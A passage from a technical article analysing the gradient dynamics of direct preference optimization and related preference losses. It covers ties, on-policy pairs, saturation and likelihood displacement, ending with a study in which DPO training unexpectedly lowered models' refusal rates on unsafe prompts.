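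To learn from preferences, DPO needs an assumption about how they depend on reward. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent.

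The usual pipeline fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on that model's rewards. DPO skips the reward model by expressing the reward through the optimal policy, with the same equation from which DRO starts:

r(y) = β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is V*, which cancels because the Bradley–Terry model contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

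P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(β log[π_opt(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π_opt(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]).

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π_opt and maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(m), where m = β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)].

The implicit margin m measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the reference policy.

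Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons can't determine the reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues show that finding the optimal policy doesn't require this level, because the constant doesn't change that policy either. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, each reward function has a policy that represents it up to a constant for each prompt.

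*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts training methods by what they try to match: the target policy, the rewards, the differences between rewards, or the probabilities of preferences. Each needs less information about the reward than the one before. DPO matches preference probabilities, since its loss, averaged over labels, is the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those implied by the policy, plus a constant.

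A better match does not guarantee a better policy. Lanchantin and colleagues note that there is no theorem for how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. On the test prompt, a model can lower its loss by fitting labels that compare A with B, even though both earn a reward of 0.

### The weight on a pair

One step of gradient descent on a pair moves the parameters along

β σ(−m) [s(y₊) − s(y₋)].

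The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) is close to 1 when the policy has moved far towards the rejected answer since training began, and close to 0 when it has moved far towards the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero, m is zero and σ(−m) is one half. The coefficient is therefore β/2 for every pair, regardless of the size of the reward gap or the probability of the preferred answer.

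Suppose a dataset contains the pair "C over A" for the test prompt. The first step is

(β/2)(s(C) − s(A)) = (β/2)(−1, 0, 1).

The probabilities of A, B and C all cancel in the difference between the scores. With β = 0.1, the step has length 0.071, about 57 times the length of the policy gradient. If the model gave C only once in a million answers, the step would be just as long, but the policy gradient would be a thousand times shorter than it is here.

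DPO still needs many steps to raise C's probability from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, because C's logit has to increase by a large amount. If we train repeatedly on this one pair in very small steps with β = 0.1, DPO takes about 176 units of training time, compared with 670 for policy gradient and 5.3 for SFT on C. If C starts at 0.01 per cent, DPO needs about 296 units and policy gradient about 6,600. Much of DPO's delay relative to SFT comes from the factor β in its gradient, which a developer can offset with a higher learning rate.

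Published accounts disagree about how DPO treats improbable answers. For a softmax policy, the score ∇π/π stays an ordinary size as an answer becomes rare, because ∇π shrinks in proportion to π. On the test prompt, the score of C has length 1.23 at a probability of one in a thousand and also at one in a million. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) writes each score as ∇π/π and concludes that DPO makes stronger updates on low-probability answers, which overstates the effect for a softmax policy.

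*P²-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for models that take images as input, argues that the sigmoid weight removes almost the whole gradient when the reference policy would hardly ever give the answers in a pair. This can't be true of the first step, because the weight depends on how the probabilities have changed, not on how large they are. A probability of exactly zero would make the log-ratio undefined, but a softmax never assigns exactly zero. The weight can become very small later, once the margin has grown, even if the preferred answer has become less likely.

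Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a formula that locates the effect of rarity. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-ratio is proportional to the product of three quantities:

- the difference between the answer's true win rate and the win rate that the policy implies
- the frequency of the answer in the preference data
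- the squared sensitivity of its log-ratio to the parameters.

If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, C has a true win rate of 73 per cent against A or B. Its implied win rate is 50 per cent at the start of training. C's rarity under the policy barely affects either figure or the sensitivity. The size of the gradient is instead affected by how rare C is in the preference data, which can consist of answers from a source other than the policy.

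### Ties and label noise

The constant weight is a drawback when two answers are equally good. A and B both earn 0, so an annotator who has to choose between them picks at random. If the annotator picks A, the first step is (β/2)(1, −1, 0), which is as long as the step that teaches the model to prefer C.

Repeated labels would reveal the tie. Let Δ = r(y₁) − r(y₂) and suppose that many annotators label the same pair as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With probability σ(Δ) they prefer y₁, and the step points along s(y₁) − s(y₂). Otherwise it points the opposite way. The average coefficient at the start is therefore

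(β/2)[σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ)] = (β/2) tanh(Δ/2).

We derive this average, and those for on-policy pairs below, directly from the loss. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for this average that also covers later steps. At those steps, the average coefficient is β[σ(Δ) − σ(m)], where m is the implicit margin of y₁ over y₂, so learning from a pair stops, on average, when the implicit margin equals the reward gap.

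| Reward gap | Labels that favour the better answer | Average coefficient, as a share of β/2 | Labels needed before the average equals its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 46% | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 1 |

Each label pushes with the full β/2, but when the gap is small, these pushes nearly cancel in the average, and what remains in any finite dataset is mostly noise. If each pair has only one label, there is no opposing label to cancel the push for that prompt. Kim and colleagues prove a version of their result for finite datasets, in which the recorded win rate replaces the true one. One label gives the winner a recorded win rate of 100 per cent, so further passes over the data keep raising it, as if repeated labels had all agreed.

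Their theorem also implies that an answer absent from the data keeps its probability. This is only approximately true of a softmax policy, because the probabilities have to sum to one. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, a gradient step on the preference "A over B" lowers the probability of a third answer, C, from 0.1000 to 0.0989 per cent.

Several variants of DPO are meant to weight pairs by how clear the preference is. Offset DPO, by Amini and colleagues, requires a larger implicit margin when an external reward model scores the two responses further apart. At the start of training, the gradient coefficient is β times the sigmoid of the required margin. For a clear pair it can approach β, twice its value in standard DPO, but for a tie, where the required margin is zero, it is still β/2.

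Houliston and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. One of their losses shifts the margin by the difference in uncertainty between the two answers, which changes nothing if both are equally uncertain. Their preferred loss multiplies each answer's implicit reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty, which they intend to weaken the gradient on uncertain pairs. By their gradient formula, however, the factor also multiplies the scores, so the first step on an uncertain pair is larger than in ordinary DPO. The gradient can weaken only later, because the inflated margin reduces the sigmoid weight faster than in ordinary DPO. In their tests with GPT-2 Medium on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the method improved overall performance over DPO. That result may reflect the later part of training, or it may not carry over to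 larger models.

Annotators could also label ties explicitly, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). In a preference model that treats both answers symmetrically, a tie is most probable at a margin of zero. A tie label therefore contributes no gradient at the start, when the margin is zero, and later pulls the margin back towards zero. A trainer who has numerical rewards can instead discard tied pairs. Either choice removes the noise from comparing A with B, but neither produces a third answer, C.

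### Pairs drawn from the current policy

In the "C over A" example, someone supplied C. Suppose instead that the model writes both answers itself, independently of each other, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. For small reward gaps, tanh(Δ/2) is close to Δ/2, and the expected first step is

(β/4) E[(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂)] = (β/2) Cov(r, s) = (β/2) ∇V.

This is the policy gradient multiplied by β/2. The middle step holds because the average product of two such differences is twice the covariance. Even when the gaps are large, |tanh(Δ/2)| never exceeds |Δ|/2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

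‖expected first step‖ ≤ (β/2) · SD(r) · √E‖s‖².

Apart from the factor β/2, this bound is the same as the one that makes policy gradient stall. On the test prompt, where the only nonzero gap is 1, the expected step is exactly 0.46β times the policy gradient.

The similarity lasts beyond the first step as long as the gaps Δ and margins m are both small. The average coefficient β[σ(Δ) − σ(m)] is then about (β/4)(Δ − m), so on-policy DPO follows β/2 times the gradient of the objective J, including its KL penalty.

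Offline training still has the weakness of policy gradient if the stored answers came from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe samples both answers of each pair from the reference policy, labels them and trains on the fixed set. At the start, the current policy is the reference policy, so the expected first step is again close to (β/2) ∇V.

With right-or-wrong rewards from a program, the trainer normally drops ties and always labels the right answer as preferred. If the model succeeds with probability p, two independent answers form a usable pair with probability

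2p(1 − p),

which is twice the reward variance. On the test prompt this is 0.2 per cent, so the model has to write about 500 pairs before DPO gets one step towards C. Each usable pair has the full coefficient β/2. Averaged over all the pairs that the model writes, including those the trainer drops, the expected first step is exactly β ∇V, by the same algebra as for GRPO.

GRPO with groups of two is even closer to this method. Bay and Yearick's formula for the share of groups with no contrast implies that the remaining groups, which have one right and one wrong answer, make up the same 2p(1 − p). In such a group, the standard deviation of the rewards is one half, and the GRPO update is half the score of the right answer minus half that of the wrong one. DPO's first step on the same two answers is β times that update. For larger groups, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a related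 result: without clipping and with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both positively weighted averages of score differences between right and wrong answers. The theorem does not specify the weights, though, and on a hard prompt the weight determines whether the model learns anything.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment, *It Takes Two*, in which GRPO performed as well with groups of two answers as with groups of 16. The guide attributes this to the contrast between right and wrong answers. It says small groups work best at success rates of 30 to 70 per cent, where 42 to 50 per cent of pairs are usable, and warns that below 10 per cent both answers often fail and give no signal.

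Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, place DPO outside the family of policy-gradient methods because it replaces the expected reward with an objective based on preferences. The objectives do differ, but DPO and policy-gradient methods can still take the same steps when the policy generates its own pairs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) finds another equivalence. Refitting DPO exactly in each round on all the comparisons gathered so far produces the same policy as fitting a reward model to those comparisons and computing its optimal policy. The DPO loss therefore provides no information about C beyond what a reward model would provide.

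The loss does matter when rewards are close but not equal. If a reward model labels the pairs by always choosing the higher score, a gap of 0.01 gets the same β/2 as a gap of 3. The reward model that gives A, B and C the rewards 0, 0.01 and 1 slowed policy gradient because it hardly separated A from B. With labels of this kind and fresh pairs, DPO's expected first step, divided by β, is about 90 times as long as the policy gradient. The model therefore learns to prefer B to A much faster, whether B really is better or the 0.01 is an error of the reward model. GRPO has a similar effect when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and in both cases nearly all the learning is about A and B.

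DPO, then, avoids policy gradient's weakness on answers the model rarely gives because the stored pairs contain those answers, not because of its loss. Supervised finetuning (SFT) before DPO may also help. When a public dataset's source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the preferred answers to bring the reference policy closer to the data. If C is among those answers, the model has already begun to learn it by imitation when DPO starts.

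### IPO, KTO and SimPO at the start of training

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) gives the loss as (h − 1/(2τ))², where h is the implicit margin without the factor β, and τ plays the role of β. At the start of training, h is zero and the coefficient on the score difference is 1/τ. As in DPO, this initial coefficient is the same for every pair.

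Even if every annotator prefers C, IPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin, h = 1/(2τ), whereas DPO would keep increasing the margin. With τ = 0.1 and the stored pairs "C over A" and "C over B", IPO multiplies the odds of C by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to only 13 per cent. C becomes the majority answer only if τ is below about 0.072. A finite target limits how far an overconfident label can push the model, but it can also keep a rare correct answer from becoming likely. Jiang and colleagues point out that both losses constrain only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both answers could become less likely at the same time.

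The choice of pairs can also affect the optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every pair of answers can appear, DPO's optimum is π_opt no matter how often each pair appears. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies general preferences, which need not follow from any reward. In that setting, DPO still has a unique optimum when every answer has some chance of being sampled, but that optimum depends on the sampling distribution and, unlike IPO's, generally has no explicit formula.

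KTO, the main baseline in the DRO experiments, raises the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) of a desirable answer above a threshold and lowers that of an undesirable answer below it. The threshold estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference. At the start, the implicit reward and the threshold are both zero, and the sigmoid's slope at zero is one quarter. The coefficient is therefore β/4 on the score of a desirable answer and −β/4 on that of an undesirable one, unless the developer weights the two kinds of answers differently. This means the step for a stored C does not shrink with its probability. If the policy writes the answers and a program marks them right or wrong, the expected first step is (β/2) ∇V, by the same argument as for DPO.

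SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, drops the reference policy and, as Shi and colleagues note, normalizes by length. Its margin is β times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token, and the loss sets a fixed target of γ for this margin. Without a reference policy, the margin starts at some nonzero value m₀, so the initial coefficient is β σ(γ − m₀), which can lie anywhere between 0 and β.

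| Loss | Coefficient at the start | Does it depend on the policy's probabilities? | Equal answers with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 on the pair | No | Cancel on average |
| IPO | 1/τ on the pair | No | Cancel on average |
| KTO | β/4 on each answer | No | Cancel on average |
| SimPO | β σ(γ − m₀) on the pair, with scores divided by length | Yes, higher if the preferred answer is less likely | Pull the two probabilities together |

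With single-token answers to the test prompt, β = 2 and γ = 0, SimPO gives "C over A" a coefficient of almost exactly 2, twice DPO's coefficient at the same β. The coefficient is 0.61 for "A over B" and 1.39 for "B over A", so random labels move probability from A to B until the two are equally likely. SimPO gives more weight to rare preferred answers than the other losses do, but it doesn't account for the starting model's preference for A, which may have been justified.

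How much this matters depends on where the pairs come from. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the reference model's scores for the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair. The differences clustered more closely around zero when that same model had rewritten the answers than for the original answers from other sources. On pairs of the model's own answers, a loss without a reference therefore starts with a weight close to DPO's β/2 more often. The pairs on which it would weight a rare answer heavily come mostly from other sources.

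### What convergence theory covers

Shi and colleagues prove a convergence rate for DPO, assuming that each answer has its own logit, gradients are exact, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts at the reference policy. If the trainer draws both answers uniformly from all answers, then after T steps the implicit margin of every pair is within 0.588^T of its reward gap. This bound does not depend on an answer's initial probability. On the test prompt with β = 0.1, a single step of the size the theorem prescribes raises C from 0.1 to 91 per cent.

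Uniform sampling makes this possible. With three answers, C appears in more than half of the pairs. For a language model, nearly all uniformly drawn strings would be nonsense. Shi and colleagues relate ordinary and on-policy DPO to the uniform case by placing a suitable distribution on the set of answers, but the proof does not cover how a rare good answer enters that set. They also show that, near the optimum, uniform sampling reduces the error by no more than a constant factor per step, while samplers that partly favour pairs with a large gap roughly square the error at each step, which is faster.

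When the policy cannot represent the optimum exactly, the source of the pairs can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs an example with one adjustable parameter between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, while DPO on pairs from the current policy reaches 4, where the expected reward is higher. The example proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

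*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct theoretical comparison of DPO with reward learning, here a pipeline that first fits a reward model to the same n comparisons and then optimizes the policy. The analysis assumes finitely many prompts and answers, Bradley–Terry preferences, a reward linear in d_R known features, and a policy whose logits are linear in d_P known features. The policy class must also contain both the reference policy and the regularized optimum. The table shows the main terms in the paper's bounds on the lost reward, without constants or coverage factors.

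| Source of error | Reward learning, then policy optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Limited training, t steps | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t |
| True reward is ε away from linear | 2ε, however much data there is | At most 2ε, and smaller if β shrinks as n grows |

Reward learning has a better bound than DPO when data are scarce or the reward is simpler than the policy. DPO's data term falls faster with n at a fixed β, but it grows without limit as β approaches zero. Setting β to about √(d_P/n) makes the data term √(d_P/n), so the two bounds then differ mainly in whether they depend on the number of reward features or policy features. If the reward is not linear, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't fit a linear reward model.

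For both methods, the bound also includes a term of up to β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the best policy. On the test prompt, this divergence is the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9, so the term grows only logarithmically with the answer's rarity. The omitted coverage factors measure how well the comparisons distinguish answers in every direction of the feature space, and they become large if no pair contains C.

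The training terms seem to favour the pipeline, but they are worst-case guarantees, not measured speeds. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, DPO's bound falls by a factor of e every 100,000 steps, the bound for reward learning every 10,000 steps, and the bound for policy optimization every step. The policy optimization bound also depends on an update that PPO and GRPO do not use. Nika and colleagues compute the exact gradient and multiply it by an inverse matrix built from the policy's features, much as natural policy gradient does. Rare answers hardly slow this update, so the comparison doesn't account for sampled policy gradient stalling on them.

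## How direct preference optimization stalls or lowers the preferred answer

DPO's first update on a stored pair of answers is as large when the preferred answer is rare as when it is common. Later updates can still become very small, and training can lower the preferred answer's probability. Both problems arise because the loss depends only on how much the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed since training began.

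### The weight fades before the ranking changes

As the implicit margin m grows from zero, the weight σ(−m) on a pair shrinks from one half towards zero. This is useful when the model already ranks the pair correctly. But if the reference policy gave the rejected answer a much higher probability than the preferred one, the weight can become small while the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

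On the test prompt, A starts out 600 times as likely as C. If we train on the pair "C over A" with β = 1 until A is only twice as likely as C, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.003, even though the wrong answer is still more likely. The table shows the training, again in very small steps, up to the point where C is as likely as A.

| β | Weight when C draws level with A | Training time to get there | Time if the weight stayed at one half |
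|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 77 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 53 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 303 | 6 |

With β = 0.1, saturation hardly matters here. It matters more for long answers, whose probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a broader argument on this effect. Let D = log[π(y₊)/π(y₋)], which is positive when the policy favours the preferred answer, and let D_ref be its value under the reference policy. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by Δr, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective has

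D_opt = D_ref + Δr/β.

The optimal policy therefore fails to favour the preferred answer whenever

D_ref ≤ −Δr/β.

For "C over A", D_ref is −6.4 and Δr is 1, so this happens when β is at least 0.156. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies with D_ref < D < 0, which have a lower loss than the reference policy but still favour the rejected answer. The weight shrinks as D approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reward-based training optimize the same objective only if no pair in the dataset meets the condition.

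That conclusion is too strong. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and are plentiful, DPO's optimum is also D_ref + Δr/β, so both methods end at the same policy, even when it favours the rejected answer. To prove that the methods differ, Yang and colleagues construct a policy with a slightly larger margin than the optimum and show that its DPO loss is lower. The proof relies on their assumption that every label favours y₊ but not on the condition, so the difference comes from one-sided labels, not from a poor reference policy. They also say that a very negative D_ref makes the gradient small, but every pair starts with the same weight.

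Their experiments do show that a poor reference policy harms DPO. They finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of a preference dataset, then used the resulting model as the starting point and reference for DPO on the remaining, correctly labelled pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests on which another model judges the answers. They propose CPO (constrained preference optimization) as a fix.

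| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs that meet the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The share of pairs in the undesirable region started at zero, rose as training began and then fell. It fell quickly under CPO, but many pairs stayed just short of D = 0 under DPO.

With the original model as reference and β = 0.1, 45.5 per cent of pairs met the condition. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the average Δr/β was 0.20, a reward gap of only 0.02, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to almost evenly split preferences. Length may also explain much of the standard deviation of D_ref, which was 46.7, since longer answers usually have lower total probability. If a good answer is less likely than a bad one only because it is longer, its lower probability isn't necessarily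 a model error.

CPO adds a bonus for D to the reward objective. The resulting loss is

−log σ(m − γ[1/π_ref(y₊) + 1/π_ref(y₋)]),

so the weight stays high until m exceeds an extra margin, which is larger for improbable answers. With the unmodified reference policy, CPO's win rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 25.1 for DPO and 25.9 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, it scored 32.6, compared with 28.9 and 30.0.

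At γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, the formula as written gives "C over A" an extra margin of 250, and it would give a long answer a vastly larger one. The weight would then stay at 1 throughout training, which is equivalent to having no weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weight can make a model degenerate, but the CPO models did not degenerate, so the code may compute the margin differently. Yang and colleagues also derive a variant whose margin grows only with −D_ref, which would be about 0.7 for this pair at β = 0.1, but they did not test it.

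Saturation happens later in training than the vanishing gradient that stalls policy gradient at the start. It affects a pair that already contains the better answer and may have a large reward gap. A smaller β or a longer run can overcome saturation, but with policy gradient, neither makes C turn up much sooner.

### Lowering the rejected answer more than raising the preferred one

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, blame the shape of the loss for DPO's tendency to teach a model what to avoid better than what to say. Let x₊ and x₋ be the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and the rejected answer. The slope of the loss in x₊, divided by its slope in x₋, has size

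x₋/x₊.

Once the margin is positive, the DPO loss is steeper in the rejected answer's ratio of policy to reference probability than in the preferred answer's. From this, without running experiments, Feng and colleagues infer that DPO lowers the rejected answer faster than it raises the preferred one, and that it therefore depends heavily on good supervised finetuning beforehand.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find it π(y₋)/π(y₊) times as steep in the preferred answer's probability as in the rejected one's. For "C over A", this ratio is 600. They call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations. But training changes a language model's logits, not its probabilities directly, and by the paper's first theorem, DPO changes the two answers' logits by equal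 and opposite amounts.

The softmax turns equal logit changes into unequal probability changes, which depend on how likely each answer already is. In the first small step on "C over A", A loses about 150 times as much probability as C gains, and over 99 per cent of what A loses goes to B. When C becomes as likely as A, each has about 5 per cent and B has 89 per cent. Further training on the same pair eventually makes C the most likely answer, and adding a second pair, "C over B", would stop B from absorbing the probability in the meantime.

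Ma and colleagues propose Balanced-DPO, which multiplies the preferred answer's log-ratio by

λ = log π(y₋) / [log π(y₊) + log π(y₋)]

and the rejected answer's by 1 − λ. The more likely answer of the two gets the larger weight. On "C over A", that means 0.07 for C and 0.93 for A, which is the wrong way round for teaching a rare answer. The method still did well in small tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On the SafeRLHF dataset, the helpfulness score rose from −0.69 with DPO to 0.78, and the harm score fell from −1.94 to −4.13. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, helpfulness hardly changed (1.38 and 1.45), while harm fell from −2.98 to −3.81. These gains show that reweighting can help, but they don't establish imbalance as the cause of DPO's problems.

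Lowering the probability of the rejected answer may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined this part of the DPO update separately from the part that raises the preferred answer. Late in training, the lowering part influenced the model's behaviour on out-of-distribution data, which suggests that it may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

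The harm depends partly on which answer training lowers. Lowering an answer on its own raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the others gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain unexpected behaviour in off-policy DPO. For a pair of single-token answers, these proportional terms cancel between the two scores, but they don't cancel in longer answers because, once the answers differ, the model predicts each later token from different preceding text.

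In models that take images as input, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy" rejected answers, to which the model already assigns low probability. The fading weight should suppress the gradient from these answers, but it often fades too little to do so. The weight can thus fade too much on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and too little on pairs that it has already learned.

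### Pairs whose scores nearly cancel

If the two answers in a pair begin with the same words, the scores of those shared tokens cancel exactly in the difference s₊ − s₋ that DPO follows. When two solutions differ only in the last digit, nearly all the token scores cancel, even though one solution is right and the other is wrong. Feng and colleagues likewise note that the gradients of similar answers counteract each other. Tied answers, by contrast, have equal rewards but can have very different scores.

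The cancellation also determines whether the preferred answer becomes more likely. After a small step along s₊ − s₋, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖s₊‖² − ⟨s₊, s₋⟩

rejected: ⟨s₊, s₋⟩ − ‖s₋‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The first quantity minus the second is ‖s₊ − s₋‖², so the margin always grows. But if the inner product exceeds ‖s₊‖², the preferred answer becomes less likely, and the rejected one falls further. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement. When the two scores have similar lengths and point in similar directions, both answers often rise or fall together.

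### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. The lost probability must go to other answers. They call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

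The original test prompt can't show this effect because each answer has its own free logit. A small step on "C over A" then raises the log-probability of C in proportion to 1 − π(C) + π(A), which is always positive. In a language model, however, the answers share parameters. The last layer has a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and computes the token's logit as the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector that represents the text so far.

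We can build a variant of the test prompt in the same way. Each answer has a fixed vector with two components, and training changes only the hidden vector, which starts at a value that gives the usual probabilities. C's vector minus A's is (0, 1), so a training step on "C over A" moves the hidden vector in that direction. Each unit of movement raises B's logit by 3 and C's by 1, and leaves A's unchanged.

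| | Vector | Start | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (rejected) | (1, 0) | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Probability of B (in neither role) | (0, 3) | 39.9% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Probability of C (preferred) | (1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls steadily and C becomes more likely relative to A, but C itself becomes twenty times less likely. C and A have the same first component, which cancels in the difference between them. That leaves only the second component, which is largest in B, so nearly all the probability goes to B even though B isn't in the preference pair.

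Greater similarity makes this worse. If C's vector were (1, 0.1), the same movement in the hidden vector would raise the margin only a tenth as much, and the DPO step would also be a tenth as long. The logit of B would have to rise by 30 instead of 3 for the margin to grow by one unit.

Razin and colleagues observed the effect even when each answer was a single token. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, in which a model answers whether it agrees with a statement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

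| Model | Trained to prefer | Fall in its probability | Among the answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is benign. In the others, the paired answers meant nearly the same thing, and probability shifted to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Results were similar with IPO and with models trained without SFT, so the DPO loss and the initial SFT are unlikely explanations. Earlier work had also attributed the effect to long answers or large datasets, but this experiment had neither.

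Training on more pairs can make displacement worse. Kim and colleagues found in an experiment that training on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as expected. In larger datasets, the gradients from one pair also affected similar answers in other pairs. They suggest that this interference may cause displacement.

### Predicting displacement from hidden vectors

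For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter as well as the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from a simplified model in which each hidden vector is a free parameter. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖².

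A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The expression has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden vectors in place of scores. The full theory multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so the CHES score sets them all to 1. Computing the CHES score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

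To test the CHES score, they used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score matched ranking them by displacement for every model. Preferred answers became more likely on the low-scoring subsets and much less likely on the high-scoring ones. Neither the edit distance between the two answers nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted the effect.

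The score depends partly on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter data.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Their most serious example concerns safety. They gave unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred. If both were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred answer. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

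The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. If refusal were the only reward, GRPO would not update on these ties, whereas DPO with a forced choice trains on each one with full weight. Both refusals can then become less likely, which leaves more probability for compliance. Choosing between the tied answers at random produced similar results, as did training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals.

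This happened with the model's own answers, so displacement doesn't require data from another source. Displacement also doesn't harm every DPO run. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, where displacement may usually be benign.

### Filtering pairs or adding supervision

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but with more pairs DPO lowered the refusal rate again. DPO also avoided the problem on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models. These results suggest using clearly distinct pairs, although filtering for them in this case meant discarding most of the data.

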